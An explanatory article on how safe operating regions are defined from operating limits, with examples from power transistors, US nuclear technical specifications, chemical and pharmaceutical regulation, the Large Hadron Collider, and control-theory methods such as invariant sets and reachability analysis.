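# Safe operating regions: how permitted operating parameters define them, and why safety has no single formal definition

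## What is a safe operating region?

A safe operating region is the set of conditions in which a particular system may run without a stated kind of harm. The system may be a transistor, a chemical reactor, a helicopter or a spacecraft, and the relevant conditions may include temperature, pressure, speed, voltage or configuration. Different fields have different names for the idea. Data sheets for electronic components list a "safe operating area". Chemical engineers speak of an "operating window", which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes as the limits and running times within which equipment works without failing. Control theorists, who study how to steer systems automatically, write about "safe sets" and "safety regions". In each case, someone has divided the system's possible conditions into those where it may run and those where it may not.

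### States, parameters and limits

Doing that sorting exactly requires a more precise term than "condition". A system's *state* is the values, at one moment, of all the quantities needed to predict what it will do next under given inputs. For example, a pendulum pointing straight down may be at rest or passing through its lowest point at full speed, so its angle alone does not determine what it will do next. Its angle and angular speed together do, so they make up its state. MIT's *Some useful definitions*, a mechanical engineering handout, adds that the set of quantities should be minimal and independent, with none determined by the others. The state at a starting time, the inputs from then on and the system's equations together determine its later behaviour.

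The *state space* is the set of all states a system could be in. Electropedia's *state space* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes it geometrically, with each quantity as an axis and each state as a point. The space has one dimension for each quantity, so the pendulum's has two. As a system runs, its state traces a path through this space. The safe operating region is the part of the space where that path should stay.

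An *operating parameter* is a quantity that people or instruments measure or set while the system runs. Some parameters are part of the system's state, such as the temperature inside a reactor, and others are outside inputs, such as a valve setting. A *limit* is a bound on one parameter or on a combination of several. The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety, lists temperature, pressure, level, flow and concentration as typical parameters that need "safe operating limits", which it bases on the equipment's design limits and the dynamics of the process. The word "limit" alone also covers bounds that a regulator sets and the ranges that operators normally keep to. According to the glossary's *Operating Limits* entry, operators' normal ranges usually relate to product quality or efficiency.

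### From a list of limits to a region

A plant manual usually gives limits as a list. Turning the list into a region takes one step of notation. Write x for the state, and for each limit write a function c_i(x) that is zero or negative when the state respects the limit and positive when it does not. A ceiling of 200 °C on a temperature T becomes c_1(x) = T − 200, and a floor of 50 °C becomes c_2(x) = 50 − T. With N limits, the region is

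R = { x : c_i(x) ≤ 0 for every i from 1 to N }.

Each limit permits a set of states, and R is the intersection of those sets. A state that breaks one limit is therefore outside R, even if it is well within the others. Adding a limit can shrink R or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. If someone omits a limit by mistake, the documented region is larger than the real one or, at best, identical to it.

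The same set can be written with a single inequality, since every c_i(x) is at most zero exactly when the largest of them is. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) uses both forms, with a threshold of 1 instead of 0. Each limit is written h_i(x) ≤ 1, and the region is the set where the maximum of the h_i is at most 1. Subtracting 1 from each h_i gives the form above, but a threshold of 1 is useful when the quantities have different units. Volts, amperes and watts have no common scale, so comparing the sizes of their excesses means little. Dividing each quantity by its own limit gives ratios that can be compared.

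The maximum has a kink wherever two limits tie for the largest value, and derivative-based methods for designing automatic controllers fail there. Liu replaces the maximum with a smooth function that has derivatives everywhere, (1/τ) · log(Σ exp(τ·h_i(x))), where τ is a positive number the designer picks. This function is never smaller than the true maximum, so the region it gives always lies within the true one and leaves out a thin layer of permitted states near the boundary. The gap between the two regions shrinks toward zero as τ grows.

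Control theorists often restrict the controller's commands as well as the system's states. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a safety region in the state space, such as a flat-sided body or an ellipsoid, and a second region of the same kind for the control commands. It counts a system as safe if its states stay in the first region while its commands stay in the second. The limits on commands matter because real motors and valves have limited capacity. Even when a state is within every limit, there may be no available command that prevents a violation a second later. For this reason *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling spacecraft, uses "safe operating region" for a smaller set inside the limits, made up of the states from which some available command can keep the system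 within bounds indefinitely. In that paper the limits are given, and the designer has to find the smaller set. The distinction hardly arises for a component that sits at one steady operating point, so such a component is a good first example.

### The power transistor

In a MOSFET, a common type of power transistor, a small voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls a large current between two others, the drain and the source. The transistor's safe operating area is a chart with the drain-to-source voltage on the horizontal axis and the current on the vertical axis. *Correlation between rectangular and triangular power pulses* (2025), an application note from the chip manufacturer STMicroelectronics, defines the area as the voltage and current levels that the device can sustain without failing, and divides its boundary into four parts.

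The right edge is the breakdown voltage, above which the device can no longer block current. The top edge is the maximum current, which depends mainly on the size of the silicon chip. The sloping left edge comes from the resistance of the transistor when it is fully on. At a low voltage this resistance limits the current, so the transistor cannot reach the states beyond the left edge, whereas it can reach the states beyond the other edges and be damaged. The edge that cuts off the upper right corner is the maximum power.

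Power is voltage times current, and inside the transistor it turns into heat. What the heat threatens is the junction, the active part of the silicon. STMicroelectronics gives the relation

P_max = V · I = (T_max − T_case) / R_th,

where T_max is the highest junction temperature the device tolerates, T_case is the temperature of its casing, and R_th is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which the junction heats up for each watt. Take a constructed device with a maximum junction temperature of 175 °C, a casing held at 25 °C and a thermal resistance of 1 °C per watt. It can dissipate 150 W. The power rating is a temperature limit restated in watts, which is convenient, because a circuit designer can calculate watts from voltage and current, while a thermometer on the casing does not read the junction.

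Suppose this device is also rated for 100 V and 10 A, and a designer wants to run it continuously at 60 V and 5 A.

| Limit | Rating | Value at 60 V and 5 A | Value divided by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 100 V | 60 V | 0.6 |
| Current | 10 A | 5 A | 0.5 |
| Power | 150 W | 300 W | 2.0 |

The state lies outside the region because the largest ratio in the last column, 2.0, exceeds 1. Voltage and current are each little more than half their ratings, but the power is double what the device can dissipate, and by the formula the junction would heat toward 325 °C. The transistor may carry at most 2.5 A at 60 V, and at 5 A it may operate at no more than 30 V.

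The highest permissible current depends on the voltage, so separate maxima for voltage and current would either allow some forbidden states or exclude some permitted ones. The first two ratings alone would allow every point in a rectangle 100 V wide and 10 A high, including the corner at 1,000 W. On linear axes, the power limit removes more than half of that rectangle and leaves about 43 per cent (ignoring the on-resistance line).

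A device can also leave the region while moving in a straight line between two permitted states, with voltage and current changing in step. The points 15 V, 10 A and 100 V, 1.5 A are both permitted, since they sit on the 150 W limit, but the point halfway between them, 57.5 V and 5.75 A, comes to about 331 W, well outside the region. The curve in the boundary isn't visible on data sheets because they use logarithmic scales for both axes, which make a line of constant power straight.

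Two axes, voltage and current, are enough for the chart only because the transistor is operating continuously. Junction temperature is also part of the transistor's state, but under a steady load, with the casing at a fixed temperature, it settles at a value determined by the voltage and current. It has no time to settle during a short pulse, so data sheets include more curves for pulses of different lengths.

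Brett Barr, an engineer who markets power transistors at Texas Instruments, adds a fifth limit to the four stretches of boundary, even for continuous operation: thermal instability. He says the other four are easy to work out from known figures for the device, but this one has to be measured, which his company does by driving transistors until they are destroyed. The instability is a feedback loop that occurs when the gate voltage is low. A patch of silicon slightly warmer than its surroundings conducts more current, which warms it further and makes it conduct still more. Eventually much of the current crowds into a tiny spot and destroys the device.

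The loop runs away when heat generation grows faster with temperature than heat removal does, that is, when V · ∂I/∂T > 1/R_th, where ∂I/∂T is the rise in current per degree. The constructed device, with its thermal resistance of 1 °C per watt, can tolerate a rise of at most 67 milliamperes per degree at 15 V, and 17 milliamperes per degree at 60 V. High voltage with low current is therefore dangerous, although the total power may look harmless. STMicroelectronics' *Low voltage MOSFET technology behavior in FBSOA* (2016) (FBSOA is the safe operating area of a device that is switched on) reports infrared images in which heat concentrated in a small part of the chip as the voltage went from 10 V to 20 V. The note also compares two transistors of the same 100 V class in this mode of operation. One passed the test up to 25 V, and the other failed above 15 V. The company writes that failures of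 this kind can occur inside the idealised chart. The intersection formula is exact only for the limits it includes, and the limits that could be calculated from a data sheet did not include thermal runaway.

### Safe for whom, and against what?

In "safe operating area", "safe" means only that the transistor survives. A transistor rated for 600 V may be well within its chart's limits at 400 V and 0.1 A, yet a person who touches its exposed terminal may die. A transistor can also exceed the chart's limits and burn out inside a closed metal box without hurting anybody. The chart's makers did not count injury to people among the harms it is meant to prevent.

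ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a live electrical terminal. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A 400 V terminal is the same hazard behind a locked panel as on an open bench, but the risk is much lower behind the panel because few people can reach it.

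The public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. The guide calls this a misunderstanding, because some risk remains in every product, and advises writers to name the purpose instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". Following that advice, the transistor's chart would be renamed, perhaps to "damage-free operating area", and fewer people would misread it.

Whether the chart concerns safety depends on the definition, and definitions differ considerably between fields. Electropedia, the IEC's vocabulary, defines *safety* as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" of the unit under consideration. If the unit is the transistor, the risk of its own destruction does not count. Jagtap and colleagues use "safety" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that the system does not violate the constraints of its physical components. The Electropedia definition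 also depends on where the outside begins. The MIT handout describes the line between a system and its environment as a matter of descriptive convenience, and notes that the same object can fall on either side of it in different analyses.

In a car's airbag circuit, a failure can damage a component, injure a passenger, or both. A power transistor delivers the current that fires the igniter, and STMicroelectronics uses this as its example of a device that must hold voltage and current within tight bounds for the length of a pulse. If the transistor fails too early, the airbag may not inflate, and the passenger may be injured. If it burns out just after the igniter has fired, the passenger is no worse off. A safe operating region drawn to protect the transistor would exclude that second case, but one drawn to protect only the passenger could include it, even though the physics is the same.

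A safe operating region is therefore always specific to a system, a stated purpose and a stated set of harms. How should engineers, operators and regulators set the region for a particular system? And can a single definition of "safe" hold for all systems?

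## Where do the limits come from?

Engineers use calculations or tests to find the *design limits*, which mark what the equipment can withstand. Regulators impose or approve *permitted limits*. Operators choose a *desired range* based on output, quality or cost. The system should run only in states that fall within both the design limits and the permitted limits, and operators hope their desired range lies inside that overlap. If it doesn't, they must strengthen the equipment, get wider permission or accept less than they wanted.

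Nuclear plants in the United States show all three clearly, because their owners must write down the limits and give reasons for them. One example is the South Texas Project, which has two pressurised-water reactors.

### What the equipment can bear

In each reactor at the South Texas Project Electric Generating Station (STPEGS), pumps push water past the hot fuel and through four parallel loops to steam generators. High pressure keeps the water from boiling away. The steel vessel and pipes that contain the water are also a barrier against the release of radioactive material. STPEGS's *Reactor Coolant System and Connected Systems*, a chapter of the plant's safety analysis report, gives the normal operating pressure as 2,235 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig), about 150 times the pressure of the air outside.

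The designers of the vessel and pipes followed a construction code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). They chose a *design pressure* and used it to calculate how thick the steel had to be. In explaining the plant's pressure limit, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, notes that the code allows a brief peak of 110 per cent of design pressure, which is 2,735 psig for South Texas (NRC, 1990). The design pressure is therefore about 2,485 psig. Both figures are conventions that a committee of engineers adopted to keep the pressure well below the level at which the steel would burst.

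A design calculation also depends on which harm the engineers are checking for. According to STPEGS, they expect about 107,900 gallons of water a minute in each loop of the plant's first reactor. When they check whether the fuel stays cool enough, they assume only 98,000, because the danger is too little water. Too much flow could damage the structures inside the vessel, so they assume 110,000 for that check. They also consider a fault in which the turbine and generator run 20 per cent too fast and the pumps speed up with them, which raises the peak flow to 120 per cent of 110,000, or 132,000 gallons a minute.

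Fuel also has design limits. NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text on boiling-water reactors, covers two limits on the heat that each foot of a fuel rod may produce. The first is meant to protect the metal tube around the fuel pellets, which expand as they get hotter and, above a certain heat rate, press on the tube and strain it. The second is meant to keep the tube from going above 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) if the reactor loses its cooling water. For some loads of fuel, this accident limit is the stricter one, and the plant's specifications can then leave out the strain limit without enlarging the operating region.

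Crossing a design limit may break something at once, weaken it slightly, or have no visible effect. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone enforces or waives the limit. The written limit, though, is only an engineer's estimate of where D ends, and it may be too high or too low.

### What an authority allows

The NRC turns design knowledge into legal duties through a plant's *technical specifications*. The regulation *Technical specifications* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 10, section 50.36) requires a company that wants to run a reactor to propose these specifications and summarize its reasons for them. The company derives them from its safety analysis report, and the NRC may add others. Once approved, they become part of the licence. For example, the NRC's *Technical Specifications South Texas Project, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (1989) is Appendix A to the plant's two operating licences.

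To derive a limit, engineers assume that the plant starts in a certain condition and that something fails, then calculate what happens next. If the barriers against a release hold, the plant can tolerate the failure from that starting condition. The calculation doesn't cover worse starting conditions, so the assumed condition becomes a limit. In the NRC manual's example, an analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig, so the specifications limit the pressure to 1,325 psig. (The example is for a boiling-water reactor, which runs at a lower pressure than the reactors at South Texas.) Assumptions about speed also become limits. Engineers assume that the control rods, which stop the chain reaction, enter the core within a certain time, so the specifications set a maximum time, and the plant has to test for the effects of wear and age.

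Section 50.36 has three main categories of limit.

| Category | What it bounds | What the operator of a reactor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | An important process variable, to protect a barrier against radioactive release | If the variable exceeds the limit, shut down, notify the NRC, find the cause, and restart only with the NRC's authorisation |
| Limiting safety system setting | The value at which an automatic protective device acts | If the device does not work as required, take appropriate action, which may include shutting down, and notify the NRC |
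| Limiting condition for operation | The lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires | If the plant does not meet the condition, shut down or follow the remedy in the specifications |

The NRC manual lists only four safety limits for a boiling-water reactor: limits on power when pressure or flow is low, the margin before the fuel overheats, coolant pressure, and the water level in the vessel.

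Where a variable has both a safety limit and an automatic protective setting, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the setting to trigger action that corrects the problem before the variable reaches the limit. At South Texas, normal operating pressure is 2,235 psig. The reactor trips, or shuts itself down, at a higher pressure. Design pressure is about 2,485 psig, and the safety limit is 2,735 psig. The trip setting must be low enough that the pressure starts falling before it reaches the safety limit, so its exact value depends on how fast the pressure can rise and on the instruments' delays and errors.

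The legal safety limit is higher than the design pressure because the design pressure is a basis for sustained operation, while the safety limit corresponds to the brief peak that the ASME code allows. A surge to 2,600 psig would exceed the design pressure but not the safety limit.

Some variables have a safety limit and a stricter limit for everyday operation. If a bundle of fuel rods in a boiling-water reactor produces too much power, a film of steam forms on the rods and keeps water off the metal, which can then overheat. The *critical power ratio* is the power at which this may begin, divided by the bundle's actual power, so a higher ratio is safer. In an invented example, if the safety limit is a ratio of 1.1 and the worst pressure surge in the analysis would lower the ratio by 0.2, the operating limit has to be 1.3. The plant receives new values for its operating limit before it restarts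 after each refuelling.

Limiting conditions for operation cover equipment as well as physical variables. The NRC requires one for each item that meets any of four criteria:

- control-room instruments that detect a serious deterioration of the vessel or pipes that hold the coolant;
- a variable, design feature or restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point;
- equipment that acts to contain an accident in the analysis;
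- equipment that operating experience or a *probabilistic risk assessment* has shown to be significant for public health and safety.

A probabilistic risk assessment is a calculation of how likely different combinations of failures are and what they would lead to.

An operator who fails to meet one of these conditions usually has some time to fix the problem. The specifications give a *completion time* for each remedy, so the permitted region includes a limit on duration, much as AIChE's operating window does. The NRC manual describes a scheme that lets a plant extend a completion time, for example from 8 days to as many as 30, if its own risk assessment supports the extension. The plant may not use the scheme to voluntarily enter a configuration in which it has completely lost a specified safety function.

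Administrative burden also affects what a licence contains. Changing a specification is slow and expensive because the NRC has to approve the change, so plants have moved some items into documents that they can revise more easily. Fire suppression systems used to be in the standard specifications but are now covered by other procedures that the licence refers to, although fires are just as dangerous as before. The absence of a limit from a plant's technical specifications therefore doesn't mean that a quantity is harmless or uncontrolled.

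The NRC's newer rules for commercial plants, Part 53, do without two of the three categories. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* (section 53.710) does not use the terms "safety limits" or "limiting safety system settings". Instead, a plant with a Part 53 licence must limit its inventory of radioactive material that could cause an excessive release in an accident, and set operating limits wherever exceeding them could lead to the failure of a required safety function. Limiting conditions for operation remain for equipment that the plant classes as safety-related. For equipment outside that class that still matters for safety, the owner needs control measures that identify who has the authority to change its configuration and ensure that every affected part of the organisation is told of the change and approves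 it.

The older rule starts with physical barriers and the variables that threaten them, while the newer one starts with safety functions, such as removing heat. This difference will probably matter most for unfamiliar designs. A reactor whose coolant runs near atmospheric pressure has little need for a pressure limit like the one at South Texas, but it must still remove heat, and its designers can limit whichever variables affect heat removal. Section 53.710 itself also doesn't include the older rule's requirement that a plant that exceeds a safety limit wait for the NRC's authorisation to restart.

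US chemical plants have much more say over their own limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes that involve more than a threshold quantity of highly hazardous chemicals. The employer must document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and must evaluate what would happen if the process went outside them, including the effects on employees. The written operating procedures must include steps to avoid or correct a deviation.

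OSHA's rule requires employers to have limits but leaves most of the judgement about their values to the people who run the plant. The employer derives the limits from the ratings of the equipment and the chemistry of the process. OSHA does not approve them in advance, though an inspector may later penalise an employer who lacks adequate limits. When a process crosses a limit, workers follow the plant's own procedure, and they don't normally need a federal agency's permission to restart. To change a limit, the employer must follow a written procedure for managing changes, but it makes the decision itself.

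### What the operator wants

The desired range is usually narrower than the permitted one. At South Texas, the operators aim to keep the pressure near 2,235 psig with a *pressurizer*, a tank in which water and steam sit in equilibrium. If the pressure falls, electric heaters make more steam, and if it rises, a spray of water condenses some of the steam. The control system makes these corrections routinely. Relief valves open only if the pressure keeps rising, and spring-loaded safety valves back them up. Both release steam into a tank of water.

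In medicine manufacturing, the ranges that protect product quality can be subject to a regulator's approval. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry, introduced the *design space* in its guideline Q8, *Pharmaceutical Development*. A design space is the set of combinations of material properties and process settings that a manufacturer has shown to assure quality. For a tablet, the settings might include the amount of water in the mixture and the force of the press. The manufacturer uses experiments and models to define the design space, then proposes it to a regulator, who assesses and approves it.

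Within an approved design space, the manufacturer can move between combinations of settings without a new approval, because such a move is not a change under the guideline. Moving outside the space is a change, and normally requires applying to the regulator again. Companies therefore have a reason to study their processes more widely, since a larger proven region means fewer applications later. Under a licence that fixed every setting at one value, even a harmless adjustment would need approval.

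In one of the guideline's examples, the design space is the overlap between the settings that make tablets dissolve well enough and the settings that keep them from crumbling. According to the guideline, separate ranges, each found by varying one parameter while holding the others constant, do not amount to a design space, just as separate maxima for voltage and current did not describe the power transistor's region. A design space is meant to keep poor medicine from reaching patients, so a combination of settings well inside it could still be bad for the machinery or the people working beside it.

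In other systems, the operator wants more of the same quantity that causes the damage. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre underground ring at CERN, near Geneva. Its scientific value grows with the number of protons in its beams and the energy of each proton, and so does the harm that a stray beam could do. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, puts the energy of one full beam at 362 megajoules. He treats the operators' task as a constrained optimisation, in which they get as much useful physics as the protective conditions allow but may not trade protection for output. If false alarms keep stopping the machine, he recommends improving the diagnostics and signal checks instead of weakening the protection requirement.

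### Four regions at the Large Hadron Collider

Sakharov divides the possible states of the collider into four regions, each inside the one before:

Ω_phys ⊃ Ω_safe ⊇ Ω_adm ⊇ Ω_op.

The machine's state includes temperatures, currents and beam energies, as well as yes-or-no facts such as whether people have access to the tunnel. Ω_phys contains every state that the machine can physically reach, including, in principle, one in which a beam circulates while people work in the tunnel. Ω_safe excludes that state because it contains only the states that meet the safety conditions. Ω_adm contains the states that are admissible with the protection now available, and Ω_op contains those in normal permitted operation.

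A state can be safe but not admissible. Suppose that a full beam is circulating normally but the beam dump, the system that removes it from the ring, is out of order. The beam is doing no damage. If a magnet's power supply then failed, though, the beam could drift off course, and the operators could not remove it in time. An uncontrolled loss of 1 megajoule, about 0.3 per cent of the beam's energy, can cause severe damage. Sakharov excludes this state because a further failure is credible.

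Whether a protective system is enough depends on timing. The monitors that detect stray particles respond in about 80 microseconds, and the interlock and the dump need up to 280 more to remove the beam, for a total of up to about 360. According to Sakharov, such protection can in principle cope with failures that take a millisecond or more to become critical. A failure that develops within three turns of the ring, at about 90 microseconds per turn, may be too fast for it. For those failures, the engineers rely on collimators and absorbers, which are solid objects placed where a stray beam will hit them before it reaches the magnets.

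Sakharov states the relation between the regions schematically. One way to spell it out is to write B for the set of protective functions that are available and define

Ω_adm(B) = { x in Ω_safe : for every credible failure starting from x, something in B stops it before it does harm }.

If a function is removed from B, there may be nothing left to stop some failures, and the states from which those failures could start are no longer admissible. Restoring the function makes those states admissible again. In symbols, if B′ ⊂ B, then Ω_adm(B′) ⊆ Ω_adm(B). Repairing the beam dump, unlike adding a limit, can therefore enlarge the admissible region, even though the magnets can withstand no more than before.

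The rule has exceptions, and Sakharov says that it is not a theorem. Operators can sometimes compensate for a missing function by running with a weaker beam or a lower magnet current, and so keep part of the region. New protection does not always enlarge the region either. Operators first have to show that it works. At the LHC, they test the protective chain with low-intensity beams before they allow stronger ones. Meanwhile, they may discover a failure nobody had considered, which removes states from the region. Sakharov applies the conditions to the path between two states as well as to the states themselves.

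A reactor's limiting conditions for operation follow much the same logic. A broken backup pump doesn't affect a core that is running normally, but the operator must repair it within the completion time or shut the reactor down, because the accident analysis is based on the pump being available. The remedies in the technical specifications also resemble Sakharov's smaller regions, because they let the plant keep running temporarily under tighter conditions.

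### When the sources conflict

Regulators have to set limits using estimates of what the equipment can bear, and they guard against only some harms. As a result, the limits usually permit some harmful states and forbid some harmless ones.

A permitted operating region can be too large because the analysis behind it missed something. On 19 September 2008, during powering tests at the LHC, an electrical fault developed into an arc that caused extensive damage and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov recounts that the helium flowed out much faster than in the maximum credible incident of an earlier risk analysis. Any permitted region that relied on that analysis included states whose consequences nobody had prepared for. The accident led to a reassessment of the failure scenario, changes to the protection, and new studies of the safety of people underground.

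A permitted state can also be harmful because the authority that set the limits was concerned with a different harm. NRC technical specifications protect public health and safety, and they cover damage to the owner's machinery only where it bears on that. The NRC manual discusses a device on boiling-water reactors that shuts off the feedwater and stops the turbine when the water level in the vessel gets too high. The NRC includes it in the specifications because a surge of cold feedwater raises the reactor's power, and the device ends the rise before the fuel crosses its limit on the critical power ratio. If the device protected only the turbine, the specifications would not include it, and a plant could wreck its turbine without breaking this part of its licence.

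Many harmless states are forbidden only because no one has tested them. A company that steps outside its design space may still make good tablets. Under the ICH guideline, finding the "edge of failure", where quality is lost, is useful but not essential, so the boundary of a design space may show only where the experiments stopped.

Completion times forbid harmless states for another reason. A reactor that is an hour past its deadline for repairing a pump may be in the same physical condition as two hours earlier, when it was still within the rules. Each hour adds about the same small risk, so the chance that an accident will happen while the pump is out of action grows with the length of the outage. If accidents that need the pump happen at a rate of λ per year, the chance of one during an outage of t years is about λt, as long as that number is small. With a made-up rate of one in a thousand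 years, the chance is about 1 in 46,000 for an outage of 8 days and 1 in 12,000 for one of 30 days. The regulator has to choose a limit, and states just beyond any limit it chooses will be nearly as safe as those just inside.

Leaving a forbidden state can sometimes be more dangerous than staying in it. The Code of Federal Regulations allows for this at reprocessing plants, which treat used reactor fuel chemically. A plant that exceeds a safety limit must take the corrective action in its specifications or shut down the affected part of the process, unless doing so would "further reduce the margin of safety". Stopping a chemical process halfway can, for instance, leave hot liquid in a vessel that wasn't designed to store it. Section 50.36 has no such exception for a reactor that exceeds a safety limit. However, section 50.54(x) has a more general exception, which lets a plant depart from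 its technical specifications in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first.

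## Is a system within all its limits always safe?

A system can be within all its limits and still be in a state from which no available command will keep it within them. For example, a hypothetical carriage runs on a straight track that ends 100 m from the start. It must stop before the end, it may travel at up to 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s each second (2 m/s²). Its state is its position p, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second, so its limits are p ≤ 100 and v ≤ 20.

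At 95 m and 6 m/s, the carriage is within both limits. Under full braking it needs v²/4 metres to stop, or 9 m, but only 5 m of track remain. Even if the driver brakes fully at once, the carriage will reach the end one second later, still moving at 4 m/s.

The carriage can still stop in time only if

v²/4 ≤ 100 − p.

At 95 m this allows a speed of at most 4.47 m/s. On a graph of speed against position, the two limits form a rectangle 100 m wide and 20 m/s high. A third of its area is states from which the carriage will overrun the track. A driver who checked position and speed only against their separate limits would get no warning in any of these states.

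Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) distinguish a system's *constraint set* from its *safe set* in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on devices that override unsafe commands. The constraint set contains every state that respects the limits, and the safe set contains only states from which the system will keep respecting them. In their example, two aircraft must stay 30 m apart. If they are slightly farther apart than that but closing too fast for either to turn away in time, they are in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

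The intersection of a system's limits is therefore only a first approximation of its safe operating region. Engineers sometimes set the limits themselves to allow for what the system will do next, as they do with the pressure at which the South Texas reactors shut down. One fixed number is enough there, but the carriage's stopping distance varies so much with its speed that any single braking point would be too late at 20 m/s or needlessly early at 2 m/s.

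### Sets that a system can stay inside

An *invariant set* is a set of states that a system never leaves once it is inside, provided it follows a given control rule. If the carriage's rule is to brake fully until it stops, the states with v²/4 ≤ 100 − p form an invariant set. If the rule is to coast at a constant speed, a moving carriage always runs off the end, so only the states where it is standing still on the track are safe. The track and brakes are the same in both cases. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the existence, size and shape of a safe set all depend on the controller.

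A designer who has not yet chosen a rule can ask whether any suitable rule exists. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls a set *control-invariant* if, from every state in it, some available sequence of commands keeps the system in the set forever. The union of two control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, because the controller can use whichever commands suit the starting state. Any given limits therefore contain a largest control-invariant set, unless they contain none. Control theorists call this largest set the *viability kernel* or the *maximal safe set*. For the carriage, it is the set above, together with the speed limit, because nothing stops the carriage sooner than full braking.

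The largest safe set can have an unexpected shape. In *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control*, Das and Yorke (2018) study a toy model of an economy whose growth rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, must stay between 0.5 and 1. A fixed formula calculates each year's rate from the previous year's, and very fast growth leads to a crash. Each year an outside disturbance shifts the result by up to 0.05. The government sees this shift and can then correct the rate by up to 0.04.

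Das and Yorke find that the safe rates lie in three separate slivers, at about 0.57 to 0.61, 0.74 to 0.75, and 0.80 to 0.81, which together cover only an eighth of the permitted range of 0.5 to 1. A rate can be well away from both limits and still be unsafe. For example, 0.7 is near the middle of the range, but the formula takes it to 0.91 the next year and 0.28 the year after. Even without any disturbance, the government's best corrections would raise that last figure only to 0.44. If the largest possible correction falls below about 0.036, the whole safe set vanishes at once rather than shrinking gradually to nothing.

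To check directly that a set is control-invariant, an engineer would have to follow every possible path forever. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo published a much easier test in 1942, in a German paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. A state that changes continuously can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so the engineer only needs to check that at every point on the boundary some available command moves the state inwards or along the boundary.

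To apply the test, we define a function h(x) that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. These signs are the reverse of those for the limit functions c_i. If h is smooth and its slope is never zero on the boundary, Nagumo's condition is that at every boundary point, some available command makes dh/dt ≥ 0.

The carriage's rectangle of limits fails the test. At p = 100, a moving carriage is leaving the rectangle at speed v, and the brakes can't prevent this because they change the speed only gradually. For the smaller set, take

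h = 100 − p − v²/4,

which is the length of track that would be left over after an emergency stop. Call it the carriage's reserve. If the carriage has acceleration a, its position changes at the rate v and its speed at the rate a, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/2)·a.

With full braking, a = −2 and dh/dt is zero. The carriage moves along the boundary of the set and stops at the 100 m mark. Any gentler braking makes dh/dt negative and takes the carriage out of the set.

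### How engineers find the set

School algebra is enough to find the carriage's safe set, but most systems need a computer. One method, *reachability analysis*, gives every state a value. Let l(x) be the present distance to the limit, with a negative sign if the system has already crossed it. The value V(x) is the smallest distance that will occur from now on if the controller does as well as it can:

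V(x) = the maximum, over all available commands, of the minimum of l along the resulting path.

The controller can keep the system within its limits if V(x) is zero or positive, but not if it is negative. For the carriage's position limit, V is the reserve h. At 90 m and 4 m/s, h is 6 m. At 95 m and 6 m/s, it is −4 m, so the carriage will overrun the limit by 4 m.

The computer lays a grid over the state space and first gives each grid point its present distance l as a value. At each point, it then tries the available commands and finds the one that leads to the state with the highest value after a short time step. The point's new value is the lower of that value and its own l. Each round of updates extends the calculation one time step further into the future. For many systems the values eventually stop changing, and the points with V ≥ 0 then approximate the largest safe set.

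The calculation can include wind and other disturbances. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes the usual approach, which is to treat the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the disturbances that do the most to push the system over its limits. A system that can stay within its limits against this opponent can also do so under any milder disturbance.

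Wang and colleagues use the example of a small car on a race track. Its five state variables are two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. The car must stay on the track and keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, so it may not stop. A state is safe only if the car can keep driving round the track indefinitely.

With 100 grid values for each variable, the carriage needs 10,000 grid points and the car needs 10 billion. A sixth variable would require a trillion points, which would take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per value. The computer also has to update every point in every round. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, puts the practical limit for grids at about five or six variables. The usual model of a small drone with four rotors has twelve variables, because the drone can move and rotate in three dimensions.

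A neural network can store an approximation of V without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate value functions on test problems with up to 80 variables. High accuracy on tests doesn't prove safety, because the network could still give a small positive value to a state whose true value is slightly negative. A controller that relies on the network would then treat that state as safe even though failure is unavoidable from it.

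Some systems have a structure that makes proving safety much less work. In a *monotone* system, increasing any part of the present state never decreases any part of a later one. The carriage is monotone because, under the same commands, a carriage that starts farther along and faster never falls behind one that starts farther back and slower. If 95 m and 4.47 m/s is safe, every state that is no farther along and no faster is safe too, so an engineer doesn't need to check those states. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use this property in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Under their assumptions, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables, but it grows exponentially for methods that ignore the structure.

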